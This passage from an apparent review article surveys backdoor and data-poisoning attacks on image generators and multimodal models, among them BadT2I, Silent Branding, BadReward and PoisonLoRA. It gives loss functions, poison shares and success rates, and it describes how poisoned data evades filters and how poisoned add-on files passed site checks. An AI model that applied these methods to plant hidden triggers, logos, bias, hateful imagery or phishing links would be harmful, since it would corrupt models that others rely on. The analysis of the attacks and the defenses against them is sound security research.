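A more promising use of several captioners is to keep a picture only if they agree on its main subject. *MONET* already includes captions from four different models, so a trainer could run this check on it without recaptioning the pictures. In the eight-encoder test, CogVLM mislabeled only 19% of the pictures, so at most 19% could have misled all three public captioners. An attacker would need at least about 650 pictures to get 125 past the check. Wu and colleagues didn't test this rule, and an attacker who knew about it could add CogVLM's encoder to the optimization. The trainer would also pay for several captions per picture and lose clean pictures that the captioners describe differently. Those are likely to include many pictures of rare subjects, which are the hardest to replace.

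## Hidden triggers, planted logos and unsafe images

Some attacks are harder to notice than one that makes the model draw a cat when the user asks for a dog. The model draws what the user asked for but adds a logo or a biased detail, or it behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger. Published success rates for these attacks range from about 1% to 100%, largely because the attackers had very different access. Some rewrote the training program, while others only added a few hundred pictures to someone else's data.

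### Attackers who control training or edit the model

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, described BadDiffusion, one of the first backdoors for diffusion models. Their targets were small models that take no prompt and simply turn random noise into a picture, such as a face. The trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise, for example a pair of glasses. The model then always produces one fixed picture, such as a cat. To teach it this, the attacker changes how the training program adds noise to the poisoned samples:

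$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the cat, $r$ is a training picture with the glasses added, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. Ordinary training has no middle term, so every picture ends up as pure noise. With the middle term, the cat gradually turns into a noisy version of the picture with the glasses, and the network learns to reverse that path. The attacker also has to change the training loss to match. The attack worked when 5% of the data was poisoned.

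TrojDiff, from about the same time, blends a whole picture into the noise instead of a small pattern, according to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024). *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of these attacks, describes VillanDiffusion as an extension of BadDiffusion to models that take prompts.

*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) put the trigger in the prompt by tampering with Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The attacker retrains the encoder so that any prompt with the trigger, which can be a single emoji, gets the same vectors as a text of the attacker's choice. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) gives the objective as

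$$L=\lVert h(p^{\tau})-h(c_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $p^{\tau}$ the prompt with the trigger and $c_t$ the attacker's text. The denoising network stays unchanged and draws whatever the false vectors describe. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a follow-up for generators with several text encoders, also assumes that the attacker can retrain the encoders.

Someone who only posts pictures online can't carry out any of these attacks, and scraped captions don't alter a frozen text encoder. The field's terminology can obscure the difference between these attacks and ones that only need poisoned data. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, classes BadDiffusion as data poisoning even though the attack also needs a modified noise process.

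Another example has "data poisoning" in its title. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker who runs the training, either as a contractor or before releasing the model as a clean one. Their method, BadT2I, normally uses an invisible character at the start of the prompt as its trigger. The model then adds a small picture in the top left corner, swaps one object for another or changes the style. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

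$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term rewards the planted behavior, and the second penalizes any difference from a frozen clean copy of the model on ordinary prompts. Zhai and colleagues weighted them equally. To turn dogs into cats, they used 250 pictures of each animal from LAION. In the captions of the cat pictures, they replaced "cat" with "dog" and added the trigger. Given the altered caption, the model learned to match the frozen copy's prediction for the original caption.

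On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best success rates were 98.8% for corner pictures, 73% for objects and 75.7% for styles. FID on ordinary prompts rose by at most 0.47 from 12.97, too little for a routine quality check to reveal the attack. The corner picture also survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhai and colleagues also tested a version of the corner-picture attack that is closer to web poisoning. It left out the clean-copy term and relied on poisoned pairs mixed into the data. The planted picture became more accurate as the poison share rose, but this version did worse than the full method on both accuracy and general image quality. An outsider's attack would fail if the trainer rewrote the captions, which would delete the invisible character, or if nobody later typed that character into a prompt.

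*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a combination of subject, action, object and scene as the trigger instead of fixed words, so the backdoor still activates when the prompt is reworded. The attack edits the matrices that produce the keys and values in the cross-attention layers until the trigger gives nearly the same keys and values as the attacker's target prompt. A second loss term keeps prompts that contain only part of the combination from activating the backdoor. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and three defenses that inspect prompts caught 2% to 25.8% of the triggered prompts.

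That attacker needs write access to the model's weights and uses no poisoned pictures, so the 100% is not evidence about data poisoning. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) similarly points out that BadT2I and EvilEdit, an earlier weight-editing attack, work only if people download a base model that the attacker has compromised.

### Unsafe images from ordinary prompts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, tested whether a modified model could produce hateful or sexual images from harmless prompts. They assume the attacker controls the fine-tuning, as a dishonest contractor or someone who uploads the model to a public platform would. The attack uses ordinary fine-tuning without a special loss function, and in its basic form every training picture is poisoned.

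The main tests used Stable Diffusion 2, four hateful memes and everyday prompts for pictures of cats or dogs. The team trained the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 poison samples and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the meme, using cosine similarity between image vectors. With five samples and prompts for cats, the similarity was 0.77 for an antisemitic caricature but only 0.53 for another meme. With 20 samples, the pictures closely resembled the meme in all four cases.

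Hateful memes are also hard to filter. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker classified one of the four as safe. A classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general was only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

The basic attack was easy to notice, however, because it spread to other prompts. After the team attacked "cat", prompts for dogs, trucks and airplanes also produced images resembling the meme. With 20 samples of the caricature, FID worsened from 40.4 to 91.9, so a company that checked the model's general quality would probably have rejected it. In one series, increasing the number of samples from five to 50 raised FID from 46.8 to 160.3.

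To explain why the attack spread to other concepts, Wu, Yu and colleagues had a clean model generate 100 pictures of each concept and compared the pictures. The attack had more effect on concepts whose pictures more closely resembled those of the attacked concept. Even trucks and cats, which people would consider unrelated, had a similarity of 60% on this measure.

This bleed-through is much wider than what Shan and colleagues found in SDXL, where the most distant 96% of concepts showed no damage. The difference is probably because Shan and colleagues mixed their poison into an update that was more than 99% clean, while the basic attack on Stable Diffusion 2 included no clean pictures to preserve the model's ability to generate trucks.

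A second experiment supports that explanation. The team added one clean dog picture to the 20 poison samples for "cat". Dog prompts produced dogs again, and prompts for trucks and airplanes recovered as well. FID fell to 49.4 for the caricature and to between 40.4 and 42.6 for the other memes. Cat prompts still produced the memes, with a slightly weaker resemblance. When the team instead added ten clean pictures of cartoon cars, a less related subject, dog prompts still gave pictures with 80% similarity to the caricature.

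The low counts of 5 to 20 samples are therefore a poor guide to web poisoning. A large scraped dataset would contain thousands of clean cats and dogs, which would limit the spread but also make the attack itself harder. The study is more relevant to people who download finished models, and light fine-tuning may not protect them. After the team trained a poisoned model on ten pictures for an unrelated prompt, cat prompts still produced images over 75% similar to the caricature.

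### Logos that need no trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* examines an attacker with less control over training but a great deal over the data. The attacker is a company that wants its logo to appear in as many generated pictures as possible, whatever the prompt. It adds the logo to pictures in a high-quality dataset and uploads the altered dataset to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Other people then download the dataset and train models on it with their own software.

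The attack works without a trigger because models can learn things that captions leave out. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated from ordinary prompts, such as one for a campfire scene. A model can link a backpack to the word "backpack" when a caption includes it, but the toy had no such word and appeared with every subject, so the model learned to add it to pictures in general.

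Anyone looking through the dataset would notice a logo pasted at random, so the researchers automate a more careful method. They first fine-tune SDXL to draw the logo. Then, several times over, they add a little noise to each picture and have the model remove it while prompting for the logo. The logo gradually appears where the model can fit it in naturally, such as on clothing. A detector finds it and compares it with reference pictures to confirm it is the right one.

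This search also changes other parts of the picture, so the program keeps only the logo and its location. It then repaints just that area of the original picture, using an add-on that matches the picture's style. In a black-and-white photograph, for example, a yellow logo becomes gray. The program then enlarges the area and sharpens the logo's details. It discards pictures in which the logo repeatedly fails to fit, such as plain snowfields.

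Human evaluators who saw 25 altered and 25 original pictures rejected few of the altered ones as manipulated, but easily spotted logos pasted at random. GPT-4o rejected altered pictures about as often as it rejected originals. The logos had almost no effect on how well the pictures matched their captions, so a filter based on CLIP scores would catch few of them.

The main tests used 3,000 pictures from Midjourney and a set of 78 tarot cards. The researchers trained SDXL on each set, generated 100 pictures from new prompts and counted how many contained the logo. They also tested two triggers on the Midjourney set. For the first, they added the common prompt phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of altered pictures only. For the second, they altered only pictures of backpacks. The counts of altered pictures in the table are correct only if all the Midjourney tests used 3,000 pictures.

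| Share of pictures with the logo | Number in the Midjourney set | Midjourney, no trigger | Tarot, no trigger | Midjourney, "4K, high quality" | Midjourney, "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 150 | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 300 | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 750 | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 3,000 | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

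With a trigger, 150 altered pictures worked about as well as 3,000 without one. The reason is much the same as for concept sparsity. Without a trigger, every clean picture, whatever its subject, trains the model to leave the logo out. If the logo appears only on backpacks, only clean pictures of other backpacks directly counteract it.

An attacker could realistically reach the proportions of altered images used in the trigger-free tests only by supplying the whole dataset. Altering a quarter of the 170 million high-resolution pictures used for the first Stable Diffusion would mean changing more than 42 million. The models also trained on each Midjourney picture 20 times and each tarot card 50 times, which gave them many chances to memorize the logo. But these conditions are ordinary for a hobbyist training on 78 cards from a stranger, and about 20 altered cards were enough to put the logo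 in one in seven generated pictures.

When the researchers trained a second model on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, the second model also produced the logo. If half of the first model's pictures contained the logo, the effect was about the same as poisoning half of a dataset. Going by the Midjourney figures in the table, the logo would fade with each generation. A model trained on a fully poisoned dataset produces the logo in 45% of its pictures, and a second model trained on those pictures would produce it in roughly 23%.

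*Silent Branding Attack* also reports an unfavorable test of Nightshade. When every altered dog image had the same cat as its target, the model reproduced one fixed cat picture. With varied target cats, the attack mostly failed or image quality fell sharply. Shan and colleagues reported much better results using a separate target for each dog image. The newer test gives example pictures instead of success rates, so it is a reason for caution about Nightshade but doesn't show how often the attack fails.

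### A biased detail behind two ordinary words

The remaining two attacks need only a limited number of samples in someone else's training set. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of ordinary words as triggers. If a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", for example, the poisoned model tends to draw a bald president in a red tie. The picture still matches the prompt, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

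To make the poison, the team had GPT-4 write prompts that included both trigger words and the biased detail, then used Midjourney to turn them into pictures. The team then removed the biased detail from each caption, so a picture of a bald president in a red tie might have the caption "a president writing a letter". The captions were incomplete but accurate, and about 80% of the pairs passed the CLIP filter that LAION used for its 400-million-picture dataset. Producing 400 usable samples cost $13 to $18.

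Training on poison alone would also bias pictures for prompts with only one of the words. To prevent this, the team added 400 clean pictures for "president" without "writing" and 400 for "writing" without "president", so the poison made up a third of this small training set. The table shows how often the planted detail appeared in 6,000 pictures from varied prompts, first with both words and then averaged over prompts with just one.

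| Words | Planted detail | Both words, clean model | Both words, poisoned model | One word, clean model | One word, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 21.7% |
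| doctor, reading | dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

The first three rows are for SDXL and the others for Stable Diffusion 2. A vision-language model counted the pictures, and its answers matched people's on 90% to 98% of the 500 checked. The paper's abstract gives a fourfold to eightfold increase, but the age bias rose only 1.6-fold because the clean model already drew old people in 44% of cases. The clean samples didn't always confine the bias to the word pair. With "professor" alone, the share of women rose from 15% to 60%.

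Naseh and colleagues also tested conditions closer to web poisoning. They mixed the same 400 poison samples and 800 clean ones into larger datasets of 10,000 to 200,000 pictures. Even in the largest dataset, where the poison share was 0.2%, the biased details appeared significantly more often than in a clean model's pictures. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures weakened the bias but did not remove it.

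Word pairs are attractive to an attacker because few captions contain both words. The team found "doctor" and "reading" together in only 791 LAION-400M captions, and only 20 of those pictures showed a dark-skinned doctor. "Einstein" and "writing" appeared together in 88 captions. An attacker with 400 samples could outnumber those clean examples while poisoning just 0.0001% of a dataset of 400 million. The attack might still fail at that scale, because the model also learns about Einstein and about writing from pictures that involve only one of them.

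Detailed machine-written captions may be a bigger obstacle, because the attack relies on captions that leave out the top hat. A caption such as "Einstein in a top hat writing a letter" would give the model a phrase to link to the hat, which might then appear only when users asked for it. The same could happen to a planted logo if the caption mentioned it. Neither study tested this weakness, which Nightshade doesn't share.

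Another group has reused the method to test a tool for removing bias. *AutoDebias* (2025) describes 17 models that the group poisoned in this way, using pictures made with FLUX instead of Midjourney.

### A copyrighted picture in pieces

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) considers a copyright owner who wants grounds to sue an AI company. The attack, SilentBadDiffusion, makes the model reproduce the owner's picture even though the picture itself isn't in the training data. It spreads parts of the picture over many training samples, none of which is close enough to the original to look like a copy.

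Suppose the picture shows a fox in a blue coat beside a red lighthouse. A multimodal language model briefly describes each of its main parts, and another program cuts those parts out. A language model then writes new captions, each including one of the descriptions, and an image generator creates a new scene around the matching part. One sample might show the lighthouse on a tropical beach and another the coat on a shop dummy. Each caption correctly describes its picture. To trigger the attack, the owner writes a prompt that combines all the descriptions, and the poisoned model reassembles the parts.

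The team measured copying with a detector that scores how similar two pictures are, and counted any score above 0.5 as infringement. The closest poison samples averaged about 0.44. In the tests with Pokémon pictures, the closest clean picture scored higher, at 0.49, so searching the dataset for near copies wouldn't single out the poison.

In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team enlarged the clean dataset while keeping the poison at an average of 118 samples. They also tested only part of the poison with 10,000 clean images. Each success rate is an average over the target images, with 100 images generated per target.

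| Poison samples | Clean pictures | Poison share | Generated images that copy the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Within this series, the success rate followed the share of poisoned samples much more closely than their number. For example, 36 poisoned samples among 10,000 pictures worked nearly as well as 118 among 30,000. In the language-model backdoors of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number mattered most. The length of training may explain the difference. If all the models in this series trained for the same number of steps, the share would determine how often each one trained on poisoned samples.

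However, the share doesn't predict success across different set-ups. In an earlier test with about 3,000 clean pictures from LAION, a 5% share gave a success rate of 17%, lower than the 25% in the first row of the table.

The attack works at a poison share of 0.20%, the figure emphasized in the paper's abstract, but at that share only about one image in 90 copied the target, even with a prompt written for the purpose. That could be enough for a lawsuit, since the target's owner can generate hundreds of images and needs only one good copy. An ordinary user would be very unlikely to produce a copy by accident.

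Getting the poison into a dataset may also be harder than Wang and colleagues suggest. They propose buying expired domains and changing both the pictures and their captions, but a domain's new owner can't change the captions in a published list such as LAION-400M. The attacker would have to publish new pages before the next scrape, and a trainer might still replace the captions with ones that don't use the chosen descriptions.

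The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack is based on tests of five versions of Stable Diffusion 1. At a poison share of 10%, the success rate on pictures from Midjourney was 18% for version 1.1, 33% for 1.2, 45% for 1.3, 48% for 1.4 and 45% for 1.5. The attack depends on the model combining several elements from one prompt, and better models do that more reliably, which plausibly explains the rise. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop in version 1.5 to its being slightly worse than 1.4 at combining elements.

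This evidence comes from five training stages of one design, though, and doesn't extend to larger or newer models. The logo attack doesn't show the same trend. With Midjourney pictures, its success rate was 28% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% on SDXL and 24% on FLUX, the newest of the three. With tarot cards, the oldest model was the easiest to poison. The models' designs and image sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, and planting a logo doesn't require a model to combine elements. But these results don't suggest that every kind of poisoning becomes easier as models improve.

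### Access, poison and results compared

The table lists the attacks from the most access to the least and includes two from earlier experiments for comparison. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by strength.

| Attack | Access needed | Victim model | Poison samples | Poison share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Training data, loss and noise process | Small models without prompts | – | 5% | A fixed picture appears when the starting noise contains the trigger |
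| BadT2I, object version | Training program and loss | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 250 | 50% | Up to 73% of images show the planted object |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | Text encoder | Stable Diffusion | No pictures | – | The trigger replaces or changes the meaning of the prompt |
| Semantic-level backdoor | Cross-attention weights | Text-to-image diffusion models | No pictures | – | 100% success |
| Unsafe images, basic version | Fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 2 | 20 | 100% | Close resemblance to all four memes, with FID up from 40.4 to as much as 91.9 |
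| Silent Branding, no trigger | Supplying the dataset | SDXL | 750 to 3,000 | 25% to 100% | Logo in 10.5% to 45% of images |
| Silent Branding, with a trigger | Supplying the dataset | SDXL | 150 | 5% | Logo in 45.5% to 48.5% of images |
| Biased details, small dataset | Adding samples | Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL | 400 | 33% | Detail in 47% to 81% of images, against 7% to 44% for clean models |
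| SilentBadDiffusion | Adding samples | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 118 | 0.20% to 2.34% | 1% to 25% of images copy the target |
| Mislabeling through captioners | Adding pictures | FLUX | 125 for each of 25 concepts | 1% each, 25% in total | 99% of images fail to show the attacked concept |
| Nightshade | Adding samples | SDXL | 100 | About 0.1% | 85% of images fail to show the attacked concept |

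## Poisoned preference data, add-on files and token-based generators

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested three ways to poison image generators without corrupting the captioned pictures in a diffusion model's main training data. The targets were people's ratings of finished pictures, the small add-on files that users install themselves, and the fine-tuning data of models that produce text and pictures with one network. These stages use far less data than pre-training, so an attacker might need far less poison.

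### Ratings that mislead a reward model

In reward tuning, people compare pairs of pictures made for the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new pictures. The generator then generates many pictures, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of pictures more likely.

The reward model learns by minimizing

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

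where $p$ is the prompt, $x_w$ the picture people preferred, $x_l$ the one they rejected, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred picture's lead grows. If bald CEOs win every comparison, the reward model learns to add points for baldness whenever the prompt mentions a CEO.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, turned this into an attack called BadReward. Their attacker can submit pairs of pictures for rating but can't choose the winner, so the poisoned picture has to win on its merits. The attacker makes a good picture of a CEO with hair, $x_b$, a worse picture of a CEO with hair, and a picture of a bald CEO, $x_t$, which the raters never see. The attacker then alters the good picture so that the reward model's image encoder $g$ gives it nearly the same code as the bald one:

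$$\min_x\;\lVert g(x)-g(x_t)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x_b\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}$$

This attack uses the same method as Nightshade but targets a different encoder. Raters choose between a good picture that has been altered and a poor one, and the reward model learns to prefer something resembling baldness. In a small test of 120 pairs with three raters, the altered picture won 91.7% of the comparisons, and the raters flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as odd.

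Repeated rounds of training then pass the bias to the generator. The team used a tuning method called Flow-GRPO, in which the generator draws a group of pictures for each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Bald CEOs score higher, so the next group contains more of them, and the same reward model again gives them higher scores. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model, so the attacker targets the generator's own image encoder instead.

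The experiment used a public set of 44,900 rated pairs and a poison share of 2%, or about 900 pairs. One reward model scored the bald CEO higher in 35% of test pairs before poisoning and in 94.5% afterward. The table shows how often the planted detail appeared in the generators' pictures.

| Phrase in the prompt | Planted detail | SDXL, clean | SDXL, reward model | SDXL, direct preference | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, reward model | SD 3.5, direct preference |
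|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident | blood | 3% | 61% | 52% | 5% | 93% | 41% |
| attractive lady | black skin | 2% | 52% | 88% | 2% | 68% | 88% |
| CEO | bald | 5% | 63% | 54% | 9% | 65% | 92% |
| fruit | strawberry | 9% | 86% | 79% | 6% | 90% | 97% |
| cat | anime style | 4% | 53% | 83% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| old | eyeglasses | 27% | 84% | 97% | 8% | 88% | 92% |

The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The clean model never did so in 256 attempts, and a reward model can only reinforce something that the generator sometimes draws. The attacker therefore has to choose a detail that already appears in some of the clean model's images. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models' images matched the text about as well as before, with CLIP scores within 0.6% of the original.

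Poison added late in training also avoids the clean reward tuning that can weaken earlier poison. Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during supervised fine-tuning so that prompts for a joker produced images of Donald Trump, but clean reward tuning then gradually weakened the effect. Such tuning is now common. In their survey of 14 well-known generators, every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report had gone through it.

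The evidence that this route works better than poisoned fine-tuning is weaker. The team compared BadReward with Nightshade and with the biased-details attack of Naseh and colleagues, both applied during fine-tuning, and found that BadReward won in seven of 12 cases. That count uses the better of BadReward's two tuning methods in each case. When the two methods are counted separately, BadReward beat the stronger of the other attacks in eight of 24 cases.

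In the same comparison, Nightshade had success rates of 52% to 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, which hints that it works on newer designs. However, the paper describes the fine-tuning pictures as directly containing the planted detail, which Nightshade's altered pictures normally don't, so the test may not have followed the original method closely.

BadReward's attacker needs access to the rating project and a copy of the reward model's encoder. The researchers trained their own reward models on top of public encoders, so the results don't cover companies that use private ones. Some developers have also replaced human raters with vision-language models, and the researchers didn't test whether those models would prefer the altered pictures. Statistical screening would help little, since six detectors each caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a setting that also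 flagged 1% of clean pairs.

### Add-on files that carry the attack

An attacker can poison a LoRA add-on file directly and share it on a site such as Civitai or its Chinese counterpart, Liblib. Chen and colleagues, whose small-scale test of Nightshade found almost no effect, developed one such attack, PoisonLoRA.

The attacker starts from a popular file, such as one that makes pictures look like oil paintings, and uses it to generate fewer than 20 pictures. The attacker then makes a second version of each, adding a Nike logo to the picture and "sportswear" to the caption. Finally, the attacker trains a new file to imitate the popular one, so anyone who installs it gets the oil-painting style they wanted, but it also draws the logo when the prompt mentions sportswear.

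Users load add-on files onto many different base models, at different strengths, and an ordinary backdoor might not survive the change. To prepare for this, the training program first shifts the file's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss $L$ most:

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2}$$

Here $\rho$ sets the length of the shift. The program calculates each update at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. Repeating this leads to weights that still work when the numbers around them change somewhat. Training took 17 to 25 minutes and used less than 9 GB of memory.

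A second version hides a password that unlocks sexual or gory pictures. The attacker edits the file's cross-attention matrices so that the password has the same effect as an explicit word. The edit uses no training pictures and took about 17 seconds.

To test transfer, the team made each file on one base model, DreamShaper, then loaded it onto seven others through the two sites' own image services. Each figure in the table comes from 100 pictures.

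| Base model | Site | Pictures with the logo | Pictures with a phishing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper | Civitai | 100% | 100% |
| epiCRealism | Civitai | 94% | 94% |
| UnfazedMajina | Civitai | 99% | 100% |
| CyberRealistic | Civitai | 98% | 95% |
| DreamShaper | Liblib | 100% | 88% |
| majicMIX | Liblib | 100% | 91% |
| GhostMix | Liblib | 83% | 92% |
| ComicTrainee | Liblib | 100% | 93% |
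| SHMILY | Liblib | 87% | 87% |

Transfer was strong, but the models were closely related. All the add-on files in the study were built for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an add-on's matrices only fit base models with the same layers. So the table doesn't show that a file made for one design would work on another, such as SDXL or FLUX.

The poison also survived merging, in which users combine several add-on files into a new one. When the team merged a phishing file with a clean one in equal parts, the link still appeared in 97% of pictures whose prompts used the trigger and both files' style words. Giving the clean file one and a half times the weight reduced this to 73%. In a chain of five merges with equal weights, the success rate stayed at 100%.

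The logo was less well hidden than the paper's summary suggests. On Liblib, it also appeared in 5% to 18% of pictures whose prompts lacked the trigger, and in up to 27% with other sampling methods. The phishing link never appeared without the trigger in these tests.

In the test that included Nightshade, Chen and colleagues compared PoisonLoRA with seven baselines. Five were general poisoning methods, including ordinary training on poisoned pictures, and two were designed for LoRA.

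| Planted content | PoisonLoRA | Best of the seven baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | 89.4% | 0% |
| Nike logo | 97.2% | 7.4% |
| Gore | 95.0% | 0% |
| Sexual content | 87.4% | 2.0% |

The gap reflects both what each attacker controls and how good the method is. PoisonLoRA's attacker designs the training or edits the weights directly, while several baselines rely on poisoned data alone. An outsider who added ten poisoned images to someone else's set of 50 would have the same control as the attacker in the ordinary-training baseline, which reached about 1% at best on the three goals reported for it.

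A second group found much the same gap. In *When LoRA Betrays*, the aim was a file that draws a car for "car" but a cat for "cool car". Ordinary LoRA training on data with a 30% poison share succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The two phrases have similar text vectors, so the clean and poisoned examples pull the same few weights in opposite directions. The group's own method, MasqLoRA, adds a term to the loss that separates them:

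$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_{\text{cat}})^2+(1+s_{\text{car}})^2$$

Here $s_{\text{cat}}$ and $s_{\text{car}}$ are the cosine similarities between the trigger's vector and the vectors for "cat" and "car". Minimizing the term makes "cool car" another name for a cat. Adding this term and giving extra weight to the noisiest training steps raised the success rate to over 99% on both models.

*LoRango* (2026) removes the trigger word. The attacker publishes two files that each work as advertised alone, and the unwanted pictures appear only when a user loads both. A site that tests each file separately could miss the attack.

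Civitai and Liblib accepted the PoisonLoRA files, which the team kept private and deleted after the tests. According to the team, the sites check preview images and look for copied files but don't inspect the weights. PEFTGuard, a detector that does inspect weights, caught every poisoned file in its better settings, including those with targets it hadn't trained on. But it also flagged 16 of 50 clean files when it had trained on the targets and 22 of 50 when it hadn't. At that rate, a large site would have to review or reject many harmless uploads.

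### Models that write and draw with one network

Unified autoregressive models generate text and pictures as one sequence of tokens, so each picture influences the text that follows it. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used this to make a single trigger word corrupt both the pictures and the text.

In the data-only version, the attacker supplies two kinds of poisoned pairs that share the same pictures. The first kind pairs a prompt containing the trigger with a picture containing a planted symbol. For example, a prompt for a bus-shelter poster might include the word "proud", and the picture would show a rainbow flag on the poster. The second kind pairs the same picture with text containing a slogan and a web link. The model learns to produce the flag in response to the word, and the slogan in response to the flag.

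The team first poisoned only the pictures. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Liquid and Janus-Pro, on 10,000 pairs, of which 100 (1%) were poisoned. The triggers were ordinary words or a Greek letter that looks exactly like "o". Prompts containing a trigger produced the planted symbol 34% to 70% of the time on Liquid and 40% to 86% on Janus-Pro.

One poisoned set then affected both pictures and text, again with 1% of the data poisoned. The table shows how often the planted content appeared in the picture, in the text and in both.

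| Trigger | Planted symbol | Liquid, picture | Liquid, text | Liquid, both | Janus-Pro, picture | Janus-Pro, text | Janus-Pro, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proud | Rainbow flag | 59% | 79% | 48% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| freedom | Anarchy symbol | 59% | 95% | 57% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| smart | Pear logo | 33% | 70% | 28% | 22% | 32% | 20% |

The text was corrupted more often than the picture, probably because even a faint or distorted symbol is enough to produce the slogan. To check that the effect depended on the picture, the team replaced the second kind of pair with one that linked the trigger word directly to the slogan. For "proud", joint success fell from 48% to 15% on Liquid and from 90% to 23% on Janus-Pro. When shown 300 pictures of the anarchy symbol from the web and from another generator, the poisoned Janus-Pro produced the planted text for 84% of them, with no trigger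 word.

The version with model access uses no outside pictures. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt that names the target, such as a request for a McDonald's poster, while the attacked model receives the same prompt with "tasty" in place of the name. Training makes the attacked model's probabilities for each picture token match the frozen copy's, and a further step links the resulting pictures to the planted text. Joint success was 43% to 65% on Liquid and 35% to 41% on Janus-Pro.

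More access didn't always give a stronger attack. On Janus-Pro, the rainbow flag and its text appeared together 90% of the time after data poisoning but only 35% with model access. The frozen copy was a weak teacher because it drew the flag in only 44% of pictures even when the prompt asked for one. The data-only attacker used finished pictures from a better generator, FLUX.2, and an attacker with model access could use them too.

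Results on other models were weaker. Data poisoning planted the symbol in 13% to 17% of Emu3's pictures. On Anole, joint success was 15% for the flag and under 1% for the anarchy symbol. The team tested only LoRA fine-tuning, so the effect on pre-training is unknown. A developer who rewrote the captions would probably delete many of the trigger words.

Training on the pairs in both directions, chosen at random, also disrupts the attack. The model then has to predict both the original prompt and the slogan from the flag picture, and the two compete. Joint success on Liquid fell from 57% to 2% for "freedom" and from 48% to 0% for "proud". This training breaks the link between picture and text but may leave the planted symbol in the pictures.

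### Does scarce data make an attack cheaper?

The table compares the amount of poison in the experiments that reported it.

| Attack | Poison | Training set | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadReward | About 900 rated pairs | 44,900 pairs | 2% |
| PoisonLoRA, logo or link | Fewer than 20 generated pictures, plus altered copies | Supplied entirely by the attacker | – |
| Earlier attacks adapted to LoRA | 10 pictures | 50 pictures | 20% |
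| Data-only attack on Liquid and Janus-Pro | 100 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 1% |

These counts are small compared with those for pre-training, where the 2% rule suggested more than a thousand poison samples even for "alien". But 100 to 900 samples is at least as many as Nightshade needed in an ordinary model update, so by that standard, poisoning the later stages doesn't take unusually few samples.

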